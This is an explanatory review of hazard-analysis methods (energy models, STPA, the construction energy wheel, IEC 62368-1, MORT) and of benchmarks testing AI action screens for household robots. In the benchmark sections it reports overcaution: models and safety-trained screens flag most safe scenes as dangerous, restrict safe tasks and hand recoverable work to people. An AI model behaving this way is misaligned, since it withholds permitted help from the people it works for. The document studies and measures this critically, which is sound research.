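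This criticism also applies to the case of the driverless forklift in Washington State. Mechanical energy crushed the dock coordinator, but that doesn't explain why the forks came down. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a *process model* of the current situation, which feedback keeps up to date. The forklift's process model showed a clear path and didn't include the coordinator, even though nothing had broken, as far as the investigators' account goes.

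Leveson also rejects the usual measure of risk, probability multiplied by severity. A screen that uses this measure treats risk as a property of the action and the scene. For Leveson, risk depends on how well the controls enforce safety constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. A household robot's constraint might be that no open pan of hot oil comes within two metres of a child. The designer would then worry less about the exact chance of a spill and more about how the robot detects where the child is.

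Leveson's method for finding such failures is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). As *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains, it starts with the losses that the people involved want to avoid. The analyst then maps who or what controls each process, identifies how each command could become unsafe, and works out what could lead to that. A family can list loss of privacy, so the method covers harms that the energy view leaves out. But if the family lists only "injury", the analyst still has to think of the bucket, the bag and the hot oil, and going through the forms of energy and negative agents is a good way to do that.

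### How much can the matrix answer?

Haddon's matrix can include many of the causes that Leveson is concerned with. In a household, the cell that held better supervision in the factory could hold a family's habit of muting the robot's alerts. Haddon also suggested drawing arrows between cells to show how factors interact. An arrow can show that the family's habits affect the robot, but not what information the robot gets or what happens when that information is late or wrong. Analysts can record a control failure in the matrix once they have thought of it, and STPA gives them a way to look for one.

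Haddon replied more directly that the analysis "does not center on causation per se". Insulation protects people from a live wire whatever their reason for touching it. Leveson quotes the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen for the opposite view, that if one trigger is blocked in a badly run system, another will set off the accident later. Leveson applies this to the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, where toxic gas escaped after a worker washed pipes without putting in a small safety disk. Leveson thinks something else would have caused a leak even if the disk had been in place.

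Both can be right, because they concern different measures. Replacing the disk blocks one trigger, while storing less of the chemical, the second of the ten strategies, limits the harm from every trigger, including those nobody has thought of. Letting the hot oil cool works the same way. Haddon's reply is strong in such cases.

The energy view is weaker for safety measures that need upkeep. The Bhopal plant had refrigeration, but managers shut it down under pressure to cut costs. They also postponed maintenance and reduced the workforce, and no single decision looked likely to cause a disaster. A household robot's safeguards could decay in the same way. Someone may turn off its screen after too many false alarms, and the lid for the oil pan may have been missing for months. Estimating the energy in the pan won't reveal either problem. A designer who took Leveson's criticism seriously would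 make the robot check for the lid before it starts frying and refuse to carry hot oil while the screen is off.

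## Has sorting hazards by energy worked in workplaces and product design?

Before a job starts, construction crews meet for a few minutes and name the hazards they expect. Some crews now do this with an *energy wheel*, a disc of icons for forms of energy such as gravity, electricity and pressure. ENR's *Book Review* tentatively traces the wheel to the oil company Chevron. Electronics makers also sort hazards by energy, because the main international safety standard for their products requires it. Both industries have tried the idea on a far larger scale than anyone in robotics, though neither was working on household robots.

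### Eighteen crews

*Strategies for Improving Hazard Recognition* (Construction Industry Institute, 2013) reports the main field trials. The research team built three tools around the same ten energy categories: a guide for scoring the quality of pre-job meetings, a computer game set on a virtual building site, and a magnetic board where crews post hazards. Six crews tried each tool.

The team scored each crew by dividing the number of hazards it named by the number present during a four-hour work period. Two safety managers and a researcher counted the hazards present by watching the work.

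On each site, three crews worked without the tool for six periods. The first crew then received it, the second crew got it two periods later, and the third two periods after that. If each crew's score jumps only when that crew gets the tool, a change in the weather or a new site rule is unlikely to be the cause.

All 18 crews improved. These are simple averages across the six crews that used each tool:

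| Tool | Hazards named before | Hazards named after | Smallest and largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting guide | 39% | 64% | 15 and 38 points |
| Computer game | 44% | 74% | 20 and 44 points |
| Hazard board | 52% | 76% | 19 and 29 points |

The crews with the board could also add hazards as they worked, which raised their average to 82%. Two journal articles that seem to cover the same crews give slightly different figures. *Enhancing Construction Hazard Recognition and Communication with Energy-Based Cognitive Mnemonics* (Albert, Hallowell and Kleiner, 2013) reports a weighted gain of 31 points from a baseline of 38% for the meeting guide. *Experimental field testing of a real-time construction hazard identification and transmission technique* (Albert, Hallowell and Kleiner, 2014) reports that the board raised the figure from 54% to 77% in planning, and by another 6 points during the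 work.

These gains are large, but they don't show that the energy categories caused them, because every tool combined the categories with something else, such as feedback, goals or a game. No crew received the same help with a different list, such as one naming cuts, burns and falls, so ten reminders of any sensible kind might have worked as well.

The scores also don't count false alarms. A crew that named every hazard it could think of would score 100%, and the only drawback on a building site would be a longer meeting. But a robot that stopped for every hazard it could think of would never finish a chore such as washing the dishes. The trials therefore support using energy categories to find possible hazards, but not to decide which of them should stop an action.

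Designers, who look for hazards long before work starts, seem to benefit too. Hallowell and Hansen (2016), in *Measuring and improving designer hazard recognition skill*, found that designers could identify 38% of construction hazards from design documents, and that energy prompts improved their performance by 27%. Designers couldn't have identified about a quarter of the hazards at the design stage. Designers of household robots face the same limit, since they can't know, for example, which owners will leave a power strip under a plant.

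### Ten categories instead of five

The wheel's categories are gravity, motion, mechanical, electrical, pressure, temperature, chemical, biological, radiation and sound. Five of these replace Gibson's single category of mechanical energy: gravity (falls and falling objects), motion (vehicles and lifting), a narrower "mechanical" category (such as rotating parts and compressed springs), pressure and sound.

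This deals with the problem that mechanical energy accounts for most injuries, but it relies on judgement, as a hazard list would. The categories also depart from Haddon's theory. "Biological" includes bacteria, which are not a form of energy, and animals, although Haddon would have classed a dog bite as mechanical energy with the dog as its vector. The difference would probably not matter to a crew discussing the bite, but someone labelling training data would need a rule for which category to use.

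The energy wheel has no separate category for lack of air. The nearest entry is inert gas, which can displace the oxygen in a closed space and is listed under chemical hazards. Flowing water is listed under motion. A crew could therefore use the wheel correctly without ever considering that a toddler could drown in a full bucket, an omission that is reasonable on a building site but not in a home.

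### What people miss without help

For *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers* (2020), Uddin, Albert and colleagues showed photographs of building work to 287 workers from 57 American workplaces. Each worker saw two of the 16 photographs and named the hazards they noticed. On average, workers recognised more than 60% of the gravity hazards, 44% of the electrical ones and about 42% of those involving motion or temperature. They recognised only 15% of the pressure hazards, 8% of the chemical ones and 5% of the radiation ones.

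The lowest figures are uncertain because the photographs contained only five pressure hazards and five radiation hazards. The safety experts also used energy categories to draw up the answer key, so the test may favour people who think in those terms. But the pattern makes sense, because a ladder without a guardrail looks dangerous, while a full gas cylinder looks the same as an empty one, both to a person and through a robot's camera.

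Kuehner-Hebert reports another explanation in *Matthew R. Hallowell*. Hallowell thinks people recognise gravity and motion hazards by instinct but have to think harder about mechanical, pressure and chemical ones. Field data only partly support this. In *Empirical measurement and improvement of hazard recognition skill*, Albert, Hallowell and colleagues (2017) analysed more than 3,000 hours of observations of 103 workers. They found that mechanical hazards were among the best recognised, while temperature, chemical, radiation and biological hazards were the worst recognised.

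Those four were still the worst after the workers had used the energy tools. A reminder to look for chemical hazards evidently doesn't help workers much if they can't tell which dust is toxic. A robot's screen will probably have a similar problem, because adding "chemical" to a prompt won't tell the robot what is in an unmarked bottle.

A short hazard list may make people overlook other hazards. OSHA's training for American construction workers concentrates on the "fatal four", which are falls, being struck, being caught in or between things, and electrocution. These caused about 70% of construction deaths between 2003 and 2015. Albert, Pandit and Patil found in *Focus on the fatal-four* (2020) that crews recognised 57% of these hazards and 18% of others, such as hot surfaces, dust and sharp objects.

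Albert and colleagues accept that their study can't show whether the list caused the gap. Nobody tested the crews before their training, so the gap could have existed without it. The fatal four also consist largely of gravity and motion hazards, which people may find easiest to see anyway. Uddin and colleagues cite research suggesting that checklists cause tunnel vision and a false sense of security, but both papers appear to use the same workers and photographs, so their results may not be independent evidence.

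### Did injuries fall?

The best evidence on whether naming more hazards leads to fewer injuries comes from the *CSRA Annual Safety in Practice Report* by Oguz Erkal, Bowley and colleagues (2025). CSRA is the Construction Safety Research Alliance, a group at the University of Colorado that studies and promotes energy-based safety. The researchers compared 14 companies that had adopted the energy wheel with 13 that had not, using records from 2018 to 2024 that cover 2.87 billion hours of work.

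Before adopting the wheel, companies averaged 1.00 recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Under American law, recordable injuries include those that need more than first aid. After adoption, the rate fell by an average of 0.43 relative to the comparison companies, and the reduction grew over time. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, so the fall was probably not just a continuation of an earlier decline.

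The companies chose to adopt the wheel, though, and many introduced other safety measures around the same time. Oguz Erkal and colleagues describe the result as a correlation.

The injury rate itself is a doubtful measure. In an earlier article, *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments*, Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023) argued that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random, and that the rate means little without hundreds of millions of hours of data. They also argued that the rate has no statistical relationship with deaths and serious injuries. Pooling 27 companies helps with the need for more data, but not with this second problem.

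Reporting habits also affect the injury rate. In a separate analysis in the CSRA report, the rate rose by about 30% at companies that had begun to consider other ways of measuring safety. Oguz Erkal and colleagues think this probably reflects more honest reporting, since managers were no longer under pressure to keep the number down. They may well be right, but a fall in the rate could likewise reflect worse reporting, and the researchers don't consider that possibility for the energy wheel's result. The wheel's result is encouraging, but a trial that assigned the wheel to some sites at random would provide much stronger evidence.

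### How many joules make a hazard serious?

Oguz Erkal and Hallowell sort hazards into three energy bands to help safety managers decide which deserve most attention. The bands come from earlier research that compared the estimated energy in incidents with the resulting injuries. Below 500 joules, the most likely injury needs only first aid. Between 500 and 1,500 joules, it needs medical treatment. Above 1,500 joules, the most likely result is a serious injury or death, and the hazard counts as "high-energy". The bands are based on the most likely outcome because almost any hazard can kill someone in the worst case.

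Few people can calculate a hazard's energy in joules on a building site, so the Edison Electric Institute, which represents American electric companies, drew up a list of 13 icons for common high-energy hazards. They include suspended loads, explosions and work more than four feet above the ground. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell estimate that the icons cover about 85% of high-energy hazards, so an observer has to calculate the energy only of hazards that aren't on the list.

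The list and the rule don't quite match. The institute's cut-off is 500 foot-pounds, or about 680 joules, less than half the 1,500 joules that Oguz Erkal and Hallowell use. A 68-kilogram person who falls four feet has about 810 joules, so the fall is high-energy under the institute's cut-off but not under Oguz Erkal and Hallowell's, although they use the same icon. The person would have to fall about 2.25 metres to reach 1,500 joules. Some icons don't use joules. The one for electrical contact, for example, starts at 50 volts because energy predicts the harm from a shock poorly.

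Written rules seem to make people's judgements more consistent. When 20 safety professionals working with the institute used their own companies' methods to decide whether incidents could have been serious, they agreed 64% of the time on average, where 50% would have been an even split. After four rounds of revising rules based on energy and protective measures, they agreed more than 95% of the time. Newcomers would probably agree less often, because these professionals had written the rules themselves. The makers of a robot data set could still learn from the exercise, since they depend on consistent labels.

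The cut-offs would be dangerous in a home. When the 85-year-old woman slips in the mopped hall, her fall involves about 470 joules, which is in the first-aid band, though she could easily break a hip. A kitchen knife can stab someone with about four joules. The bands come from injuries at work, where most people are fit adults and the worst hazards are vehicles, cranes and heights. A screen that ignored everything below 1,500 joules would miss most of the mechanical hazards a household robot can create.

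### Protection that survives a mistake

The second part of Oguz Erkal and Hallowell's method is easier to transfer to robots. For each high-energy hazard, an observer checks for a *direct control*, which is a protective measure that targets that hazard, brings the energy below the cut-off when installed and used properly, and still works if someone makes a mistake during the job. A machine guard qualifies, but training and warning signs don't, because they fail when someone forgets or isn't looking.

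The site's score is the share of high-energy hazards that have a direct control. In Oguz Erkal and Hallowell's worked example, a crew lifting a shelter over a pipe faces nine high-energy hazards. Five have direct controls, including the power lines, which are switched off. The other four include the swinging load and passing traffic, so the score is 5/9, or 56%. In the CSRA survey, 26% of 72 companies used this kind of assessment in 2025, up from 20% a year earlier. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell had not yet tested whether the score predicts injuries.

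The same test is useful for judging a robot's precautions. A lid clipped to a pan of hot oil passes, but an instruction to "move carefully" fails. The action screen also fails, because it depends on how accurately the model represents the room, so it belongs with warning signs and training. It may be worth having, but it shouldn't be a child's only protection from the oil.

### Three classes in product design

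Product designers have gone further and made energy part of the rules their products must meet. Engineers at Hewlett-Packard developed *hazard-based safety engineering*, which uses reasoning similar to Gibson and Haddon's. It treats an injury as involving, in turn, a source with enough energy to do harm, a way for that energy to travel, and a body part that receives it. The engineer identifies and classifies each energy source, works out how the energy could reach someone, puts a safeguard in the way and tests whether it works.

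Sorting hazards by energy underlies IEC 62368-1, an international standard for audio, video, computing and communications equipment first published in 2010. It replaced two older standards, IEC 60950-1 for computers and office equipment and IEC 60065 for televisions and audio. Those consisted largely of construction rules for familiar products, and they became awkward to apply when televisions began to work as computers too. Europe and the main American certifier completed the change to the new standard in December 2020.

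The standard puts energy sources into three classes according to what they can do to a person. This simplified table shows the limits for mains-frequency voltage and for the mass of equipment that might tip over:

| Class | Effect on the body | Voltage | Mass | Safeguards for an ordinary user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noticeable at most, not painful | Up to 30 V | Up to 7 kg | None |
| 2 | Can be painful, but doesn't injure | Up to 50 V | Up to 25 kg | One |
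| 3 | Can injure | Above 50 V | Above 25 kg | Two, or one reinforced safeguard |

A loudspeaker that plugs into the wall uses mains power, a class 3 energy source, so the user needs two layers of protection, such as insulation on the wire and a solid case around it. If the insulation cracks, the case still protects the user. A trained technician who opens the case may rely partly on skill, so the number of safeguards depends on the person as well as the energy. The person corresponds to the host in Haddon's framework, although the classes of person are based on training rather than frailty.

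### What the energy classes couldn't replace

IEC 62368-1 is still long and detailed, with tables of minimum distances between electrical parts, requirements for individual components, and tests for batteries. The temperature limits for hot surfaces depend on the material and the contact time. For a part touched for no more than a second, the class 1 limit is 70 °C for metal and 94 °C for plastic.

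The standard sets no numerical limits for sharp edges, so the engineer has to judge which class an edge belongs to. An edge is class 1 if it causes neither pain nor injury, class 2 if it may hurt without injuring, and class 3 if it may injure. The standard covers harmful substances separately, without the three classes. An energy-based screen has trouble with the same two hazards, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the hazards and not in the limitations of today's AI models.

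One exception is the coin cell, the flat round battery in many remote controls. It supplies about 3 volts, far below the class 1 limit, so by voltage it needs no safeguard. But if a toddler swallows one and it lodges in the throat, the current produces an alkali that can burn through the tissue within hours. The standard therefore has a clause on coin cells that requires battery compartments to be hard for children to open. The theory can explain the injury as chemical energy, but designers still needed a rule that named coin cells, because classifying products by voltage would not have identified the hazard.

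The standard shows that a large industry can use energy classes and agree on what they mean. It isn't evidence that the classes prevent more injuries than the older rules did, because electronics had already become fairly safe under those rules and products changed a great deal over the same years.

### Barriers and an early robot death

Safety engineers in the nuclear industry took up the energy theory earlier. In the early 1970s William Johnson developed the Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT) for the US Atomic Energy Commission. MORT is a large diagram for investigating accidents, which it treats as unwanted transfers of energy that reach someone or something because barriers were missing or inadequate. Energy trace and barrier analysis is based on the same idea.

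An investigator using MORT works down two main branches. One covers what happened: the energy, the person it reached, the barriers that should have stopped it, and how well people had planned, supervised and maintained the work. For each barrier, the investigator asks whether anyone provided it, whether people used it and whether it failed. In the other branch, the investigator asks why management allowed this to happen by examining its policies, how it carried them out and its system for managing risk. MORT also separates oversights from risks that managers knew about and accepted. The second branch addresses part of Leveson's criticism of energy models, though the analysis still starts from an accident and works backwards.

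The same reasoning fits early accidents with industrial robots. In 1984 a die-casting worker in Michigan who had recently taken a course on robots went inside a robot's working area, apparently to clear scrap metal from the floor. A colleague found him pinned between the back of the robot and a steel safety pole, and he died some days later. The energy came from the moving machine, and the barrier was a safety rail that a person could get past. The pole added to the danger because the robot could crush him against it.

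NIOSH responded by recommending fences with gates that stop the robot when opened, and enough clearance around moving parts to prevent trapping. Both protect workers even if they forget their training. Three decades later, the driverless forklift in Washington State lacked the same kind of protection.

A fence works because a factory can keep people away from the robot. A household robot has to work among people, so its barriers need to move with the hazard, like a lid or a knife sheath, or separate people from the hazard in time, such as by mopping when everyone is out. Barrier analysis is still useful for finding places where the barrier itself could trap someone. For example, a robot that blocks a kitchen doorway to protect a toddler could pin a child's hand against the frame.

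### What can a robot borrow in one second?

All of these methods give people time to think. A crew has a meeting, a product engineer has months and a laboratory, and a MORT investigator may spend weeks on one accident. An action screen has about a second, and it must return a decision rather than a list of things to discuss.

The methods therefore suit the robot's designers better than the system that screens its actions. Designers could classify common household objects in advance, much as IEC 62368-1 classifies the parts of a loudspeaker. Mains wiring and hot oil would be class 3, and the robot would need two independent safeguards before handling them near a person, such as a clipped lid and a closed kitchen door for the oil. Looking up a class takes almost no time, and the designers could set lower limits for children and frail adults than those used for office equipment.

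However, a stored class can go out of date. A kettle is harmless when cold and class 3 when it has just boiled, so the robot would have to store a rule for each state and then check which state the kettle is in. Some hazards, probably including buckets of water and plastic bags, would also need their own entries, as coin cells do.

The energy wheel is the easiest method to copy because its ten words fit into any prompt. But it works on people by reminding them of hazards they know about and haven't thought of. A language model may omit different hazards, or it may list hazards easily but judge them much less reliably. The crews' results support checking more than once. Crews with the hazard board found another 6% of the hazards after work had begun, when they could see things that nobody had predicted in the meeting. A robot that has already screened its plan should likewise check again when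 it enters a new room.

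## Do injury-based categories make robot screens more accurate?

The main tests of robot screens don't show whether injury-based categories improve accuracy, because each test uses only one set of categories. They do show how often screens are wrong, which errors are most common, and how much it helps a planner when the screen identifies the right kind of danger. EMBGuard's test is the most relevant because Choi and colleagues based its seven categories partly on injury records.

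### Scores on real photographs

Choi and colleagues trained EMBGuard in two sizes, with 2 and 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), starting from small versions of the open model Qwen-3-VL. About 7,800 of the 15,100 training pairs were dangerous, and the rest were safe. They left the model's image-processing part unchanged because retraining it improved the detection of danger but made the explanations worse.

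The test consists of 329 photographs from the researchers' homes and surroundings, each paired with an action. The action is dangerous in 179 cases and safe in 150. The cases cover all four types illustrated earlier with the plant and the power strip.

A screen that answered "dangerous" every time would be right in 179 of the 329 cases, or 54.4%. This is a useful baseline for the results:

| Screen | Dangerous or safe? | Right category | Right hazard |
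|---|---|---|---|
| Always "dangerous" | 54.4% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% | 56.8% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.8% | 58.1% | 33.4% |
| EMBGuard, 4 billion | 54.3% | 50.3% | 14.6% |
| EMBGuard, 2 billion | 51.6% | 44.6% | 7.4% |
| Qwen-3-VL, 4 billion, before training | 47.3% | 51.0% | 10.5% |

The last two columns count only the dangerous cases that the model flagged. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the first question but beat the constant answer by only four points. With 329 cases, each score has a standard error of nearly three points, so that lead is uncertain. The larger EMBGuard did no better than the constant answer, though it would be more useful in a kitchen because a screen that blocked everything would be worthless there.

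Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's yes-or-no score by seven points, but the model named the right category about as often as before. If learning the categories had produced the gain, the category score should probably have risen too. This only hints that the gain came from something else, because the category scores before and after training cover different sets of flagged cases, and the 2-billion-parameter model did get better at naming categories.

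The photographs contain enough information for a much higher score than the models achieved. On a sample of 40, four students answered the yes-or-no question correctly 85.6% of the time, compared with 55.5% for GPT-5.1 and 50.5% for each EMBGuard model. The sample is small, but a 30-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Even the students identified the intended hazard in only 63.6% of the cases scored for this, so some of the reference answers may be too narrow.

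EMBGuard did better on 563 computer-generated cases, which Choi and colleagues had kept out of its training data, than on real photographs. The larger version scored 71.2% on the generated cases, where always answering "dangerous" would score 63.8%. EMBGuard may have learned patterns specific to the image generator, but that can't fully explain the drop on real photographs, because the much larger Qwen-3-VL-32B, which had no such training, also fell, from 71.8% to 49.7%.

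### How many alarms are false?

Gemini 2.5 Pro's main fault was excessive caution, as it labelled 83.3% of safe scenes dangerous. If that figure describes the same 329 photographs, its overall score implies that it flagged about 93% of the dangerous ones. A screen that flags dangerous scenes only slightly more often than safe ones gives very little information when it raises an alarm.

Ordinary chores should set off fewer false alarms than these photographs, because Choi and colleagues designed the safe cases to trick the screens. They also tested the screens on whole tasks in a simulated home, taken from *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which a robot must deal with a hazard at a particular point. They chose 59 tasks with a single risky step each and had the screens judge every step. On these tasks, nearly four in five of Gemini 2.5 Pro's alarms were false.

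Newer models raise fewer false alarms. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on 1,092 tasks, each with a single image. For each task, the model had to choose whether to proceed, refuse, ask for missing information or proceed with precautions. A false alarm here is any answer other than "proceed" when the task is safe as it stands.

| Test | Model | Unsafe cases flagged | Safe cases flagged |
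|---|---|---|---|
| EMBGuard's photographs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 93% | 83% |
| Steps of IS-Bench tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 57% |
| Steps of IS-Bench tasks | GPT-5.1 | 64% | 29% |
| Steps of IS-Bench tasks | EMBGuard, 4 billion | about 71% | 39% |
| EmbodiSafety's images | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 75% |
| EmbodiSafety's images | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 49% |
| EmbodiSafety's images | GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 42% |

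The two approximate figures are derived from other published scores. In EmbodiSafety, "unsafe" includes tasks that needed only a question or a precaution. Rates from different tests aren't comparable, but the newer models did improve within EmbodiSafety. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged unsafe tasks 1.3 times as often as safe ones, and GPT-6 Astra flagged them 2.2 times as often. The newer models missed slightly more dangers but raised far fewer false alarms, and some of the remaining false alarms only add a needless precaution.

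EMBGuard's results don't show that training on injury-based categories reduces false alarms. On the simulated tasks, EMBGuard flagged more safe steps than GPT-5.1 but also caught more risky ones, so neither was clearly better. GPT-5.1 presumably had the same seven categories in its prompt, since Choi and colleagues scored its choice of category too. The comparison is therefore between a small model trained for this task and a large one that wasn't, both using the same list.

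Safety training can also make a model too cautious. Cui and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on their own 40,000 examples. On the single images, the share of unsafe tasks it allowed fell from 65% to 7%. But in a second set of tasks, each shown over several images, it wrongly restricted 72% of the safe ones, up from 47% before training. It also handed the task to a person in 56% of the cases where the robot could have recovered from a mistake by itself, up from 7%.

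### Visible dangers crowd out the rest

The strongest evidence that categories matter in training is the pattern of dangers that models predict. Choi and colleagues found that untrained models predicted fire, electricity, slips and cuts too often, and under-detected crushing, contamination and chemical exposure. When the models predicted the wrong category, it was often one of the more conspicuous dangers.

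A flame or a bare blade looks dangerous in a photograph, but recognising contamination usually requires some knowledge of what happened earlier or will happen later. A chopping board wet with chicken juice may look the same as one wet with water, and the illness comes only after someone eats salad prepared on it. Choi and colleagues concluded that the models were relying on what stood out in the picture rather than on how the harm would happen. Construction workers also recognise chemical hazards poorly, so the problem isn't unique to AI.

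EMBGuard's answers were spread more evenly over the seven categories, probably because its developers wrote scenarios for every category, including the inconspicuous ones. If they had instead collected pictures that looked dangerous, most of the pictures might have shown fires and knives.

But any list that included crushing, contamination and chemicals would have had the same benefit, wherever its categories came from, because it would have prompted the researchers to write those scenarios. The test has 26 cases of crushing, 21 of contamination and 19 of chemical exposure. It can't reveal dangers that all seven categories omit, such as drowning.

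### What is the right category worth to a planner?

When Choi and colleagues compared planners' remedies with those of human annotators, a correct description of the hazard helped more than a correct category, as noted earlier. Setting out the four results as a grid shows when the category matters:

| | Right category | Wrong category |
|---|---|---|
| Right description of the hazard | 90.4% | 78.5% |
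| Wrong description of the hazard | 58.6% | 28.4% |

A correct category goes with a gain of 12 points when the description is right and 30 points when it is wrong, so the category seems to work mainly as a backup for the description. For example, if a screen misidentifies a blender in the sink as a saucepan but still reports an electrical risk, that report can prompt the planner to check for something plugged in.

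A wrong category can also mislead a planner even when the description is correct. In one of the researchers' examples, the screen correctly described a pan whose handle stuck out but called it a fire risk, and the planner then dealt with the wrong danger.

On these tasks, the larger EMBGuard named the right category 40% of the time and the right hazard 23% of the time. If category errors and hazard errors are independent, the percentages in the grid roughly imply that a planner would choose the annotators' remedy about 51% of the time. Perfect categories would raise this to 66%, and perfect hazard descriptions would raise it to 83%. A designer with time to improve only one should probably work on the descriptions.

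These figures may exaggerate the value of both, because Choi and colleagues sorted the cases by the mistakes the screens made instead of assigning right and wrong labels at random. A cluttered picture could cause the screen to mislabel a case and also cause the planner to do badly, whatever label it received.

The planner also never got a description without a category, so the 12-point difference might mean that a correct category helps, or only that a wrong one makes results worse. In the second case, a designer could do nearly as well by leaving the category out.

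### Naming the injury is the easy part

ASIMOV-2.0 uses hospital diagnosis codes as its categories and tests how well models predict injuries. It contains 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 images that test the robot's physical limits. For each written scenario, Jindal and colleagues had models choose the most likely injury from four options, then judge whether a proposed action would eliminate the risk, reduce it, increase it or leave it unchanged.

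In September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all identified the likely injury correctly more than 90% of the time. The best score was 74% for identifying the effect of an action and 66% for rating how severe the likely injury would be after the action.

These models could already predict a diagnosis from a written description of an accident, so better injury categories would have had little left to improve. An action screen depends more on knowing what the robot's next step will change. Categories based on forms of energy might help with that, since they draw attention to what an action releases, but Jindal and colleagues did not test them.

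Written scenarios also make the task easier by stating what is in the room. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27 points lower at recognising risks on video than on text, and GPT-5 scored 40 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by less. A household robot gets its information from a camera, so the video scores better indicate how it would perform.

The five- to ten-second videos show a safe situation turning into an accident. Models had to identify the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury. This roughly tests the pre-event phase of the Haddon matrix, although the last chance may come slightly after that phase, for instance when a knife is already falling from the worktop. Five people marked each video, and Jindal and colleagues kept only those on which the five largely agreed.

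Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by 0.75 seconds on average, and 56% of them fell within half a second of the human answer. The direction of the error matters more than its size, because a robot that stops 0.75 seconds too late has let the accident happen, while stopping too early only wastes a moment. Gemini tended to err early more than GPT-5 did.

In the third part, models had to point to objects that a robot could handle within stated limits, such as a maximum weight. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of the answers included an object that broke the limits.

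Newer models have superseded all of these. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) reports significant gains in following safety instructions and monitoring human safety, but gives no scores. Parada (2026) announced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. The benchmark tests whether the model that directs a robot refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks for help when it is uncertain.

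Cui and colleagues' results suggest that current models recognise dangers better than they deal with them. In tasks that unfold over several images, even when the models recognised both the need for precautions and the danger itself, GPT-6 Astra proposed an inadequate next step or inadequate precautions in 27% of cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 20%. Better categories wouldn't correct these failures, because the models had already identified the danger.

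### Telling the same model more

Lu and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of safety information with IS-Bench, which has 161 household scenarios with 388 hazards in a physics simulator. For each hazard, the robot must meet a condition either before or after a risky step. For example, it should move a bottle of oil off the stove before lighting the burner, and turn the burner off after cooking. About a quarter of the conditions apply before the risky step.

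The order of a robot's actions matters because the robot can create a danger and then remove the evidence. If it puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate, a check at the end would find nothing wrong.

They ran the same models with three different prompts. The first contained a general reminder to consider hazards. The second told the model to list the risks before planning. The third stated the exact safety conditions for the task. The table shows how often each model met the conditions that applied before a risky step:

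| Model | General reminder | List the risks first | Exact conditions given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 45% | 94% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24% | 52% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 63% | 100% |

These models could nearly always handle a hazard once someone pointed it out, so their main problem was noticing it. Conditions that applied after a step were much easier to meet. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 90% of them with just the general reminder, perhaps because a model can tell from its own list of actions that it has left the burner on.

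A set of categories in the prompt would fall between the second and third columns, because it would give the model more information than "list the risks" but less than "move the oil bottle". The gap between those columns, 37 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49 for GPT-4o, is therefore a rough upper limit on how much any list of categories could have helped these models. Current models may notice more risks unaided, which would leave less room for improvement.

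Injury-based categories should also be compared with other ways of helping a model notice hazards. When Lu and colleagues drew boxes around the objects in the images, the share of hazards that models named before planning rose by an average of 13.5 percentage points, even though the boxes contained no safety information. If a robot overlooks the oil bottle, better vision may help as much as better categories of harm.

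Requiring GPT-4o to list the risks first also reduced the share of tasks it completed, from 81% to 54%, while the share it completed safely stayed at 34%. Giving it the exact conditions raised the share completed safely to 68% and lowered overall completion only slightly, to 76%.

### Three checks on a robot arm

Most of these tests use pictures or simulations, but *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also tests a screen on a physical robot arm. The system has three gates. The task gate checks the user's request and can end the task. The action gate checks each step the planner proposes. The commit gate runs just before the gripper opens or the robot pours something, since a release that looked safe at the start of a movement may be unsafe by the end.

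At each gate, a fast model called Jev processes the camera images and returns a safety score between 0 and 1. If the score is too low at the second or third gate, the planner must generate an alternative. A check takes about two seconds, compared with 12 or more for a general-purpose model. In simulation, the gates lengthened the average run by less than 2%, mainly because these robots are slow and a run takes about four minutes.

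Zhu and colleagues tested the system on 92 simulated tasks, with three runs each, and 13 physical ones. They counted a run as harmful if it caused harm or probably would have done so without intervention, as when GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. The table shows the harmful runs without and with the system:

| Planner | Simulation | Physical robot (13 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0% | 2 → 0 |
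| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 5 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | 3 → 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 2 → 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | 10 → 5 |

The results are impressive, particularly because the robots also completed slightly more tasks safely. But even with no harm in 13 runs, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 20%, and the physical tests used silicone knives, imitation liquids and a mannequin.

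It is also unclear how much the gates contributed to the results. Along with the gates, Zhu and colleagues gave the planner a written policy of 13 safety rules, which the planners in the comparison runs didn't have. The task gate stopped only about half of the harmful requests in simulation, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest themselves. The rules may therefore have mattered more than the gates. The researchers did not test the two separately because of the cost.

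The policy is essentially a list of hazards with instructions. It covers flames near things that burn, electrical devices near liquids, sharp edges near people, and choking hazards near infants. Many of the rules closely match the test tasks. For example, one rule forbids carrying open drinks over objects that must stay dry, and two of the 13 physical tasks involve carrying milk over a phone or a power strip.

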